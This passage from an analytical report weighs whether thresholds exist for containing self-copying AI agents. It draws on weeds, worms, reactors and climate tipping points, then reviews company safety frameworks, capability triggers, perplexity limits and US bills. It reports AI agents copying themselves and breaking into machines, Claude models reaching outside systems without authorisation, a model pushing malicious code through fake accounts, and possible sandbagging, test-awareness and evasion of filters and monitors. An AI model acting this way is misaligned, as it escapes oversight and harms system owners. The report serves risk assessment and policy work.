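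EPPO also describes a scoring system that estimates the effort needed to clear an infestation. It multiplies the infested area by the sum of four scores, for access to the sites, how hard the plant is to detect, its biology and how well the treatments work. If the scores add up to 10, an infestation of 5 hectares needs 50 units of effort and one of 500 hectares needs 5,000. An agency with 1,000 units available could clear up to 100 hectares. The point of no return comes from the limit on the agency's effort, like the break-even number for the crew that could remove only ten cases per round. Users have tried the system on only a few agricultural weeds.

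Whether a weed can be eradicated depends on more than the area it covers. *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* ranks the ability to prevent new arrivals first, followed by the next most commonly cited factors, the size of the infestation and the lifespan of the seeds. *Some general principles for weed eradication programs*, by Groves and Panetta, adds the time between detecting a weed and acting. One of its cases is kochia, which farmers in Western Australia had sown deliberately. The campaign against it began within a year or two of its introduction and succeeded, even though the plant had reached more than 3,000 hectares. Kochia's short-lived seeds also helped.

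The limit on what people can eradicate has moved a long way. Veitch and Clout (2002), in *Turning the tide*, report that New Zealand was clearing Norway rats from islands of up to 11,000 hectares, more than a thousand times the size of the islands where it had first succeeded about 40 years earlier. They list five conditions for success:

- planning the work properly;
- committing to finish it;
- putting every member of the population at risk;
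- removing them faster than they reproduce;
- preventing them from coming back.

All five conditions for eradicating an invasive species also apply to stray AI agents. Putting every member at risk requires a way to reach every copy, and removing them faster than they reproduce means keeping the reproduction number below 1. Preventing their return is the hardest condition to meet if the weights are public, because anyone can start a new population from a saved file. Buried seeds pose a similar problem, but saved weights don't lose viability with age as seeds do.

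Public opposition can also stop an eradication that is technically easy. Veitch and Clout describe how animal rights campaigners in Italy prevented the removal of a small new population of grey squirrels. The campaign to keep GPT-4o was a milder example of such opposition, though GPT-4o was not spreading.

The figures for California cannot be used to estimate how many machines a group of agents could occupy before eradication became unlikely. People have to search for weeds on foot, hectare by hectare, while a company can search a million of its own computers with one command. The effort of searching computers therefore depends less on the number of machines than on how many owners have to cooperate. Ten thousand infected machines in one company might be easier to clear than a hundred spread across a hundred companies.

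### Computer worms: speed and coverage

Worms are the closest precedent for self-spreading agents. A worm is a program that uses a security flaw to copy itself from one computer to another without anyone opening a file. Code-Red infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours in July 2001. Slammer, released in January 2003, spread far faster. Its infections doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and within ten minutes it had reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it used six months earlier.

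In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues calculated how quickly defenders would have to respond to such a worm. If each infected machine tries *r* random internet addresses a second, and *N* of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses belong to vulnerable machines, an infected machine finds a victim every 4.3 billion / (*r* × *N*) seconds on average. Code-Red tried about ten addresses a second and had 360,000 potential victims, so each infected machine took about 20 minutes to find one.

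If defenders block each infected machine within 20 minutes, it infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. Simulations gave the same threshold. Slammer's doubling time implies that defenders would have to block each machine within about 12 seconds, which is too fast for any response that waits for a person.

Filtering works better than blocking machines one by one. Once defenders can recognize the worm's code, they can block it from any machine, including those they don't yet know are infected. In the simulations, filtering extended the deadline for Code-Red from 20 minutes to two hours. A worm that tried addresses a hundred times as fast as Code-Red would reduce the deadline to two minutes.

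These deadlines assume that every network takes part. Moore and colleagues simulated Code-Red on a map of the real internet with a two-hour response time. With filters at three quarters of customer networks, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept it below 5 per cent, because most traffic passes through them. Even with filters at the 100 largest providers, a worm ten times as fast as Code-Red reached at least 18 per cent of vulnerable machines, however quickly the providers responded, because it spread through the 0.3 per cent of routes between networks that they did not cover.

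The simulations suggest that the response to AI agents must be automatic if they spread quickly, and that beyond a certain speed, closing the remaining gaps in coverage helps more than responding sooner. The evidence on speed is fairly reassuring so far. The full weights of GLM-5.3 are almost four billion times larger than the Slammer worm, which was 404 bytes long. In the Palisade tests, each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, so defenders who removed every copy within half an hour would have stopped the spread. Agents that rely on a model running elsewhere would not be slowed in this way, because they need to copy only a small program.

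Filtering may work less well against AI agents than against worms. A filter can stop a worm because every copy uses the same code and exploits the same flaw, whereas the agents in the Palisade tests broke into machines with different weaknesses. Moore and colleagues observe that if a worm looked different on every machine, filtering would be no better than blocking machines individually. The deadline for containing a worm as fast as Code-Red would then go back to 20 minutes.

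Past computer worms did a lot of damage without causing a lasting catastrophe. One estimate put the cost of recovering from Code-Red and its variants at more than $2.6 billion. It took 16 days for most machines to be patched, and thousands were still vulnerable after six weeks. A contributor to *Santa Fe city government computers knocked out by worm*, a discussion among network operators, said that administrators had completely eradicated the Morris worm of 1988 but that Code-Red, Slammer and others were still around. The internet kept working with large numbers of infected machines, and providers treated worms as a capacity problem.

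This record is evidence that failing to remove every copy need not be a disaster, but it is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. Slammer had no instructions to damage files, and restarting a machine removed it. No worm of that period could look for a new flaw after people had fixed the old one.

### Reactors: how slow neutrons make a fast process controllable

Nuclear reactors are the best counterexample to the idea that people cannot safely work close to a threshold. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of further splits that each one causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, so a reactor running at constant power has a *k* of exactly 1. (Turing's comparison between a mind and an atomic pile used the same threshold.)

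Most of the neutrons appear immediately, and in a typical water-cooled reactor they cause the next round of splits within about a ten-thousandth of a second. If all neutrons behaved this way, a *k* of 1.001 would multiply the power about 22,000-fold in one second, too fast for operators or mechanical control rods to respond.

About 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 appear about 13 seconds later on average, when fragments of the split nuclei decay. Without these delayed neutrons, a *k* of 1.001 would fall to about 0.9945 and the reaction would die out. The reaction can therefore grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrive, and its power takes about 40 seconds to double instead of a small fraction of a second. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor, in Chicago in December 1942, the reaction doubled roughly every two minutes and people controlled it by hand.

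This protection ends when *k* reaches about 1.0065, less than 1 per cent above its value in routine operation, because the immediate neutrons can then sustain the reaction by themselves. In January 1961 someone pulled the main control rod too far out of SL-1, a small American military reactor. The reactor's power rose from almost nothing to nearly 20 gigawatts in about four milliseconds, and the explosion killed all three people present.

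For AI, this suggests looking for slow steps that the whole process depends on. Suppose each stray agent produces 1.2 successors on average, but a quarter of the new copies run on rented servers that are available only after a week of identity checks. Without those copies, the reproduction number would be 0.9, too low for growth. The population would therefore grow only as fast as the checks allow, giving defenders days instead of hours to respond. Human work may limit the speed of AI research in a similar way. If so, full automation would resemble a reactor reaching the point where it can sustain a chain reaction without delayed neutrons.

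The delay in a reactor is a property of uranium, so the operator can't remove it. Delays in AI are easier to remove, because a company can drop a human approval step to save time, and agents can move to a supplier that doesn't check identities. Reactor operators also know *k* very precisely and have had decades to study how it responds to heat, fuel and control rods, whereas nobody can measure the reproduction number of AI agents to within 10 per cent.

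### A feared threshold that physics ruled out

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They feared that the explosion would heat nitrogen until its nuclei reacted with each other, releasing enough energy to heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction irreversibly around the planet.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report. It works in four steps:

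1. For the reaction to spread, newly heated air must produce energy faster than it loses energy.
2. Nobody had measured how often hot nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a rate about as high as the size of the nuclei allows, and a large release of energy each time.
3. Hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air around it. Physicists could calculate this loss from well-established theory.
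4. They compared the gain and the loss at each temperature.

Energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the report's one "disquieting feature", that the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at very high temperatures. Even then, the reactions could replace only about 63 per cent of the energy lost. This is equivalent to a reproduction number below 1 under assumptions chosen to make it as high as possible.

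According to the report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, reaching such temperatures would also take much larger bombs than those being considered, and even a large enough volume of hot air would lose still more energy as electrons transferred it to light. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, argued more simply in an article reprinted as Bethe (2020) that the material around the bomb would be much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, so nuclear reactions in that material would be less frequent than in stars.

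Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still wanted further work after the calculation because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1954 nuclear physicists were badly wrong about a related question, the yield of a thermonuclear bomb. The American Castle Bravo test produced 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, mainly because the designers had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing.

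AI has no comparable theory. The Los Alamos team could list the reactions that mattered, set an upper limit on their rate and calculate the losses from known laws. But nobody can list every way an agent might get into a computer, and no law limits its chance of success. The impossibility proofs do not fill this gap, because they are about perfect checkers. The supply of electricity and processors limits the number of agents, but it would allow far more than the 1,200 involved in the July incident.

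A narrower version of the argument may still be possible. In one case of Crawley and Tanaka's model, losses are so heavy that the population cannot grow even if every attempt succeeds. This case resembles the nitrogen calculation because it assumes the worst about ability and relies on the losses. Suppose a test network has no unused processors and wipes every machine once a day. If its engineers could prove that each agent can add at most 0.5 others a day on average, the population would shrink however clever the agents were. The proof would apply only to that network, and only if the agents could not interfere with the wiping.

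### Climate: warning signs without a date

Some parts of the climate may have tipping points, including the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and the AMOC, a system of Atlantic currents that carries warm water north. Researchers cannot experiment on these systems, so they look for warning signs in past records. The best-known sign is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point.

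A simple equation shows why this happens:

d*x*/d*t* = −*b*(*x*² − α)

Here *x* is the state of the system, such as the strength of a current, *b* sets the speed, and α measures how far the system is from its tipping point at α = 0. The system settles at *x* = √α. After a small push, it returns at a rate of 2*b*√α, which shrinks to zero as α does. If *b* is 1, reducing α from 1 to 0.01 cuts the rate from 2 to 0.2, so recovery takes ten times as long. As α shrinks, each measurement also becomes more similar to the one before it (higher autocorrelation), and random disturbances produce larger swings (higher variance). Researchers can look for both changes in a record of the system's behavior without knowing α.

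The method has had some success with the distant past. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes how researchers looked for slowing down before eight ancient climate shifts. It says sediment from the tropical Pacific gave an excellent prediction of one of them, the Earth's change from a tropical to an icehouse state about 34 million years ago. But the researchers already knew that each shift had happened and when.

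Predicting the date of a future shift is much harder. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested three methods on artificial data from a system that could not tip, so any date they predicted was wrong. One method gave a date every time, another in about three quarters of cases, and the most careful in about half.

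They then examined a published forecast that the AMOC would collapse around the middle of this century. When they applied the same method to other records of sea temperature, and to other ways of inferring the current's strength from them, they got dates from the 2000s to after 4700, and sometimes no date. When they accounted for uncertainty in the data, the possible range ran from 2050 to infinity. Part of the problem was that earlier decades had fewer measurements, and filling the gaps with estimates can create a false trend in the variance.

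Ben-Yami and colleagues consider detecting critical slowing down much more reliable than forecasting a tipping date, because detection requires showing only that the system has become less stable. For the AMOC, the evidence of lost stability remains significant after allowing for gaps in the data.

Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, is more sceptical. Slowing down can occur before changes that are not catastrophic, and it does not show which of several possible states a system will enter. The theory also assumes that conditions change slowly enough for the system to keep up. If they change fast, the system can tip before the old state becomes unstable. Researchers cannot check their methods against earlier cases of human-caused tipping, so Lohmann argues that they need a very strong theory first.

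Many systems may not have a sharp threshold. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large analysis of field data in which ecosystems rarely showed a detectable threshold response to a small change in conditions. It suggests that variable and adaptable systems might avoid tipping by responding gradually. This would be a fair objection to assuming that AI must have a tipping point because lakes and ice sheets do.

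A shrinking population of stray agents would show slowing recovery under the model of independent spread. The table uses the earlier example, in which the threshold is a 10 per cent chance of success.

| Chance of success | Time for the stray population to halve |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 3 intervals |
| 8% | about 7 intervals |
| 9.5% | about 28 intervals |

A company could therefore release a fixed number of test agents into a sealed network every month and record how long its defences take to clear them. If that time kept rising, the company would know its margin was shrinking, even if it could not measure the agents' chance of success directly. Unlike the climate researchers, it could choose the size of the disturbance and repeat the test as often as it liked.

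The drill would give little warning if the chance of success jumped from 5 to 12 per cent when a new model arrived, because the population would never spend time near the threshold. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* notes that the methods usually need long, continuous and detailed series of measurements. These are hard to obtain because companies replace their models every few months. Like the climate forecasts, the drill could reveal a loss of stability but could not reliably predict when containment would fail.

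### What a comparison can contribute

An analogy can suggest a mechanism and a quantity to measure, but it cannot supply the value of a threshold in AI or show that one exists. Values do not transfer reliably even between similar hazards. SARS and influenza are both respiratory viruses, but using the θ of one to plan for the other would be a serious mistake. Whether a threshold exists also depends on details that differ from case to case. The weeds, for example, simply become harder to remove as the area they cover grows.

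| Hazard | What to measure in AI | Where the comparison is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | Share of copying completed before detection | A virus cannot plan to hide its symptoms |
| Invasive species | Chance of removing every copy, by number of machines and owners | Computers can be searched remotely |
| Computer worms | Response time and share of networks covered | A worm cannot look for a new flaw |
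| Reactors | Share of growth that depends on a slow step | The delay in uranium cannot be removed |
| Atmospheric ignition | Upper limit on gains and lower limit on losses | AI has no theory that sets general limits |
| Climate | Recovery time after a small, deliberate disturbance | New models can arrive in sudden jumps |

People can also easily choose a comparison that supports a conclusion they have already reached, such as the SL-1 reactor accident if they expect disaster or the Slammer worm if they don't. Two differences between AI and all these hazards help correct for this bias, and they support opposite conclusions.

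AI agents may adapt to countermeasures on purpose, which makes most of the comparisons too reassuring. Pathogens also adapt. Thompson and colleagues cite the Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus, which caused a surge of cases in Britain and required strict new measures, but that variant arose through random mutations over months. By contrast, OpenAI's repairs in July 2026 kept its agents off the internet for only a day after testing resumed. A success rate measured against one set of defences may therefore be out of date soon after the defences change.

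Some of the comparisons are too alarming because AI agents also need computers that people own. The owner of a data centre can cut its power, and a network operator can disconnect it, whereas people have no similar way to deprive weeds of soil. Shutting agents off this way is most effective while capable ones still need rare, expensive processors.

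## Thresholds in company rules and law, and how they are tested

Cutting off an agent's computers works best early, so someone has to decide in advance what would justify it. AI companies try to do this with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt under a company rule or a law. Such a rule is useful only if a test detects the ability while there is still time to act.

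### From a feared ability to a rule

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by leading AI developers, describes how companies specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. They then link test results to decisions about developing or releasing a model. Writing a rule of this kind takes four decisions:

1. Name the ability, such as helping someone with basic training to make a biological weapon.
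2. Choose a test. Novices might simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, so that testers can measure how much the model raises their success rate.
3. Set a trigger below the level that would be dangerous.
4. State what happens when a model reaches the trigger, such as tighter security for its weights or a halt to its release.

The distance between the trigger and the danger level is the safety margin. Suppose containment fails at an ability of 100, and ability rises by 5 points a month. The company tests every three months and needs four months to install stronger safeguards. If a model passes the trigger just after a test, ability can rise by 35 points before the safeguards are ready. If the tests can also underestimate ability by 10 points, the trigger has to be at 55 or lower. In general,

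trigger = *D* − *a* × (*i* + *b*) − *e*

where *D* is the danger level, *a* is the monthly rise in ability, *i* is the interval between tests, *b* is the time needed to build safeguards and *e* is the largest likely error. If faster research doubled the rise to 10 points a month, the trigger would have to drop to 20. Allowing for a sudden jump worth seven months of progress, like Epoch AI's central estimate for Mythos Preview, would have the same effect. Most real thresholds are verbal descriptions, so companies choose their margins by judgement.

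### What the companies' rules cover

The three best-known frameworks handle loss of control in different ways.

| Framework | Loss of control | Replication | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | Regular reports arguing that the risk is low | No longer a trigger | An early-warning threshold |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Under study, as the ability to undermine safeguards | Under study, no longer a trigger | A trigger with two levels |
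| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Levels of ability to evade oversight | No longer a trigger | Triggers for speeding up and for automating research |

In November 2026, OpenAI added a requirement for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

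Air and colleagues trace how replication's role shrank in two of these frameworks. Anthropic's policy originally made replication a trigger for ASL-3, a package of stronger safeguards. The 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" instead, which was meant to prompt further testing and faster preparation of safeguards but did not require the ASL-3 package. The 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to those it researches, so it no longer holds up releases. OpenAI tracks only risks that meet several criteria, including being measurable and new, and it judged that replication did not yet meet them.

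This change is defensible, since an agent that can copy itself but cannot hide would not last long, but a trigger is supposed to take effect before the danger arrives. In 2026, the year Anthropic dropped replication from its ASL-3 thresholds, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working copy of another model in 81 per cent of the Palisade runs.

Much of the warning about loss of control now depends on the threshold for automated research, which has problems of its own. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, and did not think the argument adequately supported that conclusion. In an updated review, METR objected that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, so a threshold set at full automation might be reached too late.

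Anthropic revised the threshold before its next report, in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but finds it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A threshold gives poor warning if evaluators with extensive access to private data, as METR had, cannot settle whether a model has crossed it.

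### Showing that an ability is absent

A single success proves that a model has an ability, at least under the conditions of the test, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because a different prompt, better tools or another attempt might have worked. Companies' rules let them continue only while a dangerous ability is absent, so they need evidence of absence, which is harder to get.

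Repeating a test makes it more likely to reveal a rare success, but many attempts may be needed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 100 failures in a row, *p* could still be 3 per cent, because a model with that success rate would fail all 100 attempts about once in every 21 tests. At that rate, if 10,000 agents made one attempt each, about 300 would succeed.

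Tests also become less useful as models improve. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. The company can then no longer cite low scores as evidence that a model lacks the ability. It can ask staff how much the model helps them, but METR's research has found that people's estimates in such surveys are poorly calibrated.

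### Why a passed test may not show safety

Testers may put too little effort into drawing out a model's abilities. They have weeks, whereas users and anyone who steals the model have months and can apply methods invented after the test. A model might also underperform on purpose ("sandbagging") to avoid closer supervision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes.

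A model that recognises it is being tested may behave well only during the test. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 in March and disagreed with the company most on this issue. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment tests. Those tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested that more misbehaviour remained undiscovered.

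The UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which models targeted real people, led to a similar dispute. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5, the most aggressive model tested, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested. Either cause would produce good scores, so repeating the same tests would not settle the dispute.

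A model can also do harm if it acts recklessly because it mistakes a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

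Anthropic's search for these cases also shows how easily a check can miss something rare. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts involving internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January, that it did not find until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

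Small trials have the same weakness when they are used to predict what will happen in a large deployment. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks on average, a trial of 1,000 tasks has a 99 per cent chance of missing it, but ten million tasks in real use will produce about 100 cases. Prediction is even harder when agents cooperate, because 16 agents may fail at something that 10,000 can do together.

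A test result also applies only to the version of the model tested. Liu and colleagues found that contaminating as little as 1 to 5 per cent of the data used in further training could make a model dishonest in unrelated areas. A modest update could therefore invalidate an earlier passing result.

### METR's October review

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but not fully negligible" for the company's summer 2025 models. By August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk "low".

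Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August rating for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk of catastrophe, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

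The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. If the risk is low because the models cannot yet cause a catastrophe, the conclusion will not hold once more capable models arrive. Anthropic's argument also relies on safeguards as a backup in case a model has severe hidden misalignment in every setting, but the company claims only that they would then be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

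Some of the evidence also comes too late to guide a decision about release. In its March review, METR said it was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such experience is useful for judging models of similar ability, but a company cannot have it before the first release, and it does not help if the first failure is irreversible.

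Cotra (2026) concludes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. Cotra also thinks companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, so much more published evidence is needed first. Outside investigators could supply some of it by comparing companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a trial of this, covering the risk of rogue deployments inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

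### Perplexity as a limit

Because tests of separate abilities are hard to interpret, some people would rather set limits on a general measure of progress. In November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it falls as predictions improve. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69.

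OpenAI has proposed that companies agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

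Log-perplexity would fall through that narrow window in about seven weeks at the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for OpenAI's models since February 2026. At the rate before then, it would have taken about 11 months.

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but raised three objections. Perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, companies can change the figure by altering how they train or test a model, and a limit would encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's evidence. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

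In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 downloadable reasoning models and estimated that ability rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, against 13.3 points for the best downloadable models. On those figures, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. It could slow progress less in practice, because companies would put more effort into methods the limit did not cover.

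Log-perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total −ln *p* of 12. If one divides the passage into 12 tokens and the other into 15, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct for this.

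Deliberate cheating would be harder to correct. Ivanov's example is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is. Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity is harder to game than most of the alternatives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports perplexity as one measure among several but warns that it misses at least half of what matters.

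The most serious weakness is that nobody has linked any perplexity value to a failure of containment. A company could measure its model's perplexity exactly and still not know whether the limit was too high or too low.

### Limits on computing power and speed

Older rules set their thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. A company knows roughly how many operations it will use before training begins, so these rules can apply before a dangerous model exists. But if software efficiency doubles every six months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take a quarter as many in a year.

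Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, still prefers caps on computing power to limits on what a finished model can do. Under limits on finished models, researchers would keep improving their methods, and AI capabilities could jump when the limits ended or when someone who had stolen those methods ignored them. Capping the computing power available for research would also slow progress on the methods.

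Amodei wants the law to include "speed limits" that stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement, along with risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and a slower pace at the frontier. With a speed limit, nobody needs to know where the threshold lies, provided abilities improve no faster than defences. But regulators would have to compare the two rates, and there is still no common scale for them.

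Congress had three major AI proposals before it in early December 2026, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Transformer compares the three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.
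- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it passed in January 2027 they would begin in mid-2028, after the dates in both Amodei's and Cotra's forecasts.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, but a leaked draft from Anthropic would have overridden many of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the draft as stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that passing it would have been better than passing nothing.

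### A five-part test for threshold claims

Before anyone writes a threshold into a rule, the person proposing it should be able to supply five things:

1. **The quantity** that is supposed to cross the threshold.
2. **The predicted value**, or at least a range, at which the outcome changes.
3. **The measurement** that would show how close the quantity is.
4. **The refuting observation** that would make the person give up the claim.
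5. **The time left** to act, given how fast the quantity is changing.

Crawley and Tanaka's condition for independent spread passes when applied to a particular network. One such network would be a sealed test network with the same rates of loss and addition as the earlier example, where the threshold was a 10 per cent chance of success. Amodei's warning that a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months does not pass.

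| Part of the test | Spread in the test network | Takeover of the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Each agent's chance of success | The swarm's capabilities, with no scale |
| Predicted value | 10%, calculated beforehand | None |
| Measurement | Release agents and count successes and survivors | None proposed |
| Refuting observation | Large populations keep shrinking at 15%, or keep growing at 5% | Unclear, since good safeguards could also explain a quiet year |
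| Time left | Six months, if the chance is 7% and rises by half a point a month | 6 to 12 months from September 2026 |

The claim about the test network could still be false, and a single new model could use up the six months. The claim also applies only to that network, because real defenders may remove agents faster or slower. But a company could run the experiment and act on the result.

Amodei's warning, too, could be true despite failing the test. It may justify precautions worth having anyway, such as outside evaluators and better monitoring, but a regulator could not derive a specific limit from it. Amodei could fix much of this problem by defining a takeover as, for example, an AI keeping control of 1 per cent of the world's connected machines despite a month of efforts to remove it. Researchers could then test agents against copies of typical networks, and Amodei could state in advance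 which results would show that the danger was further away than he feared.
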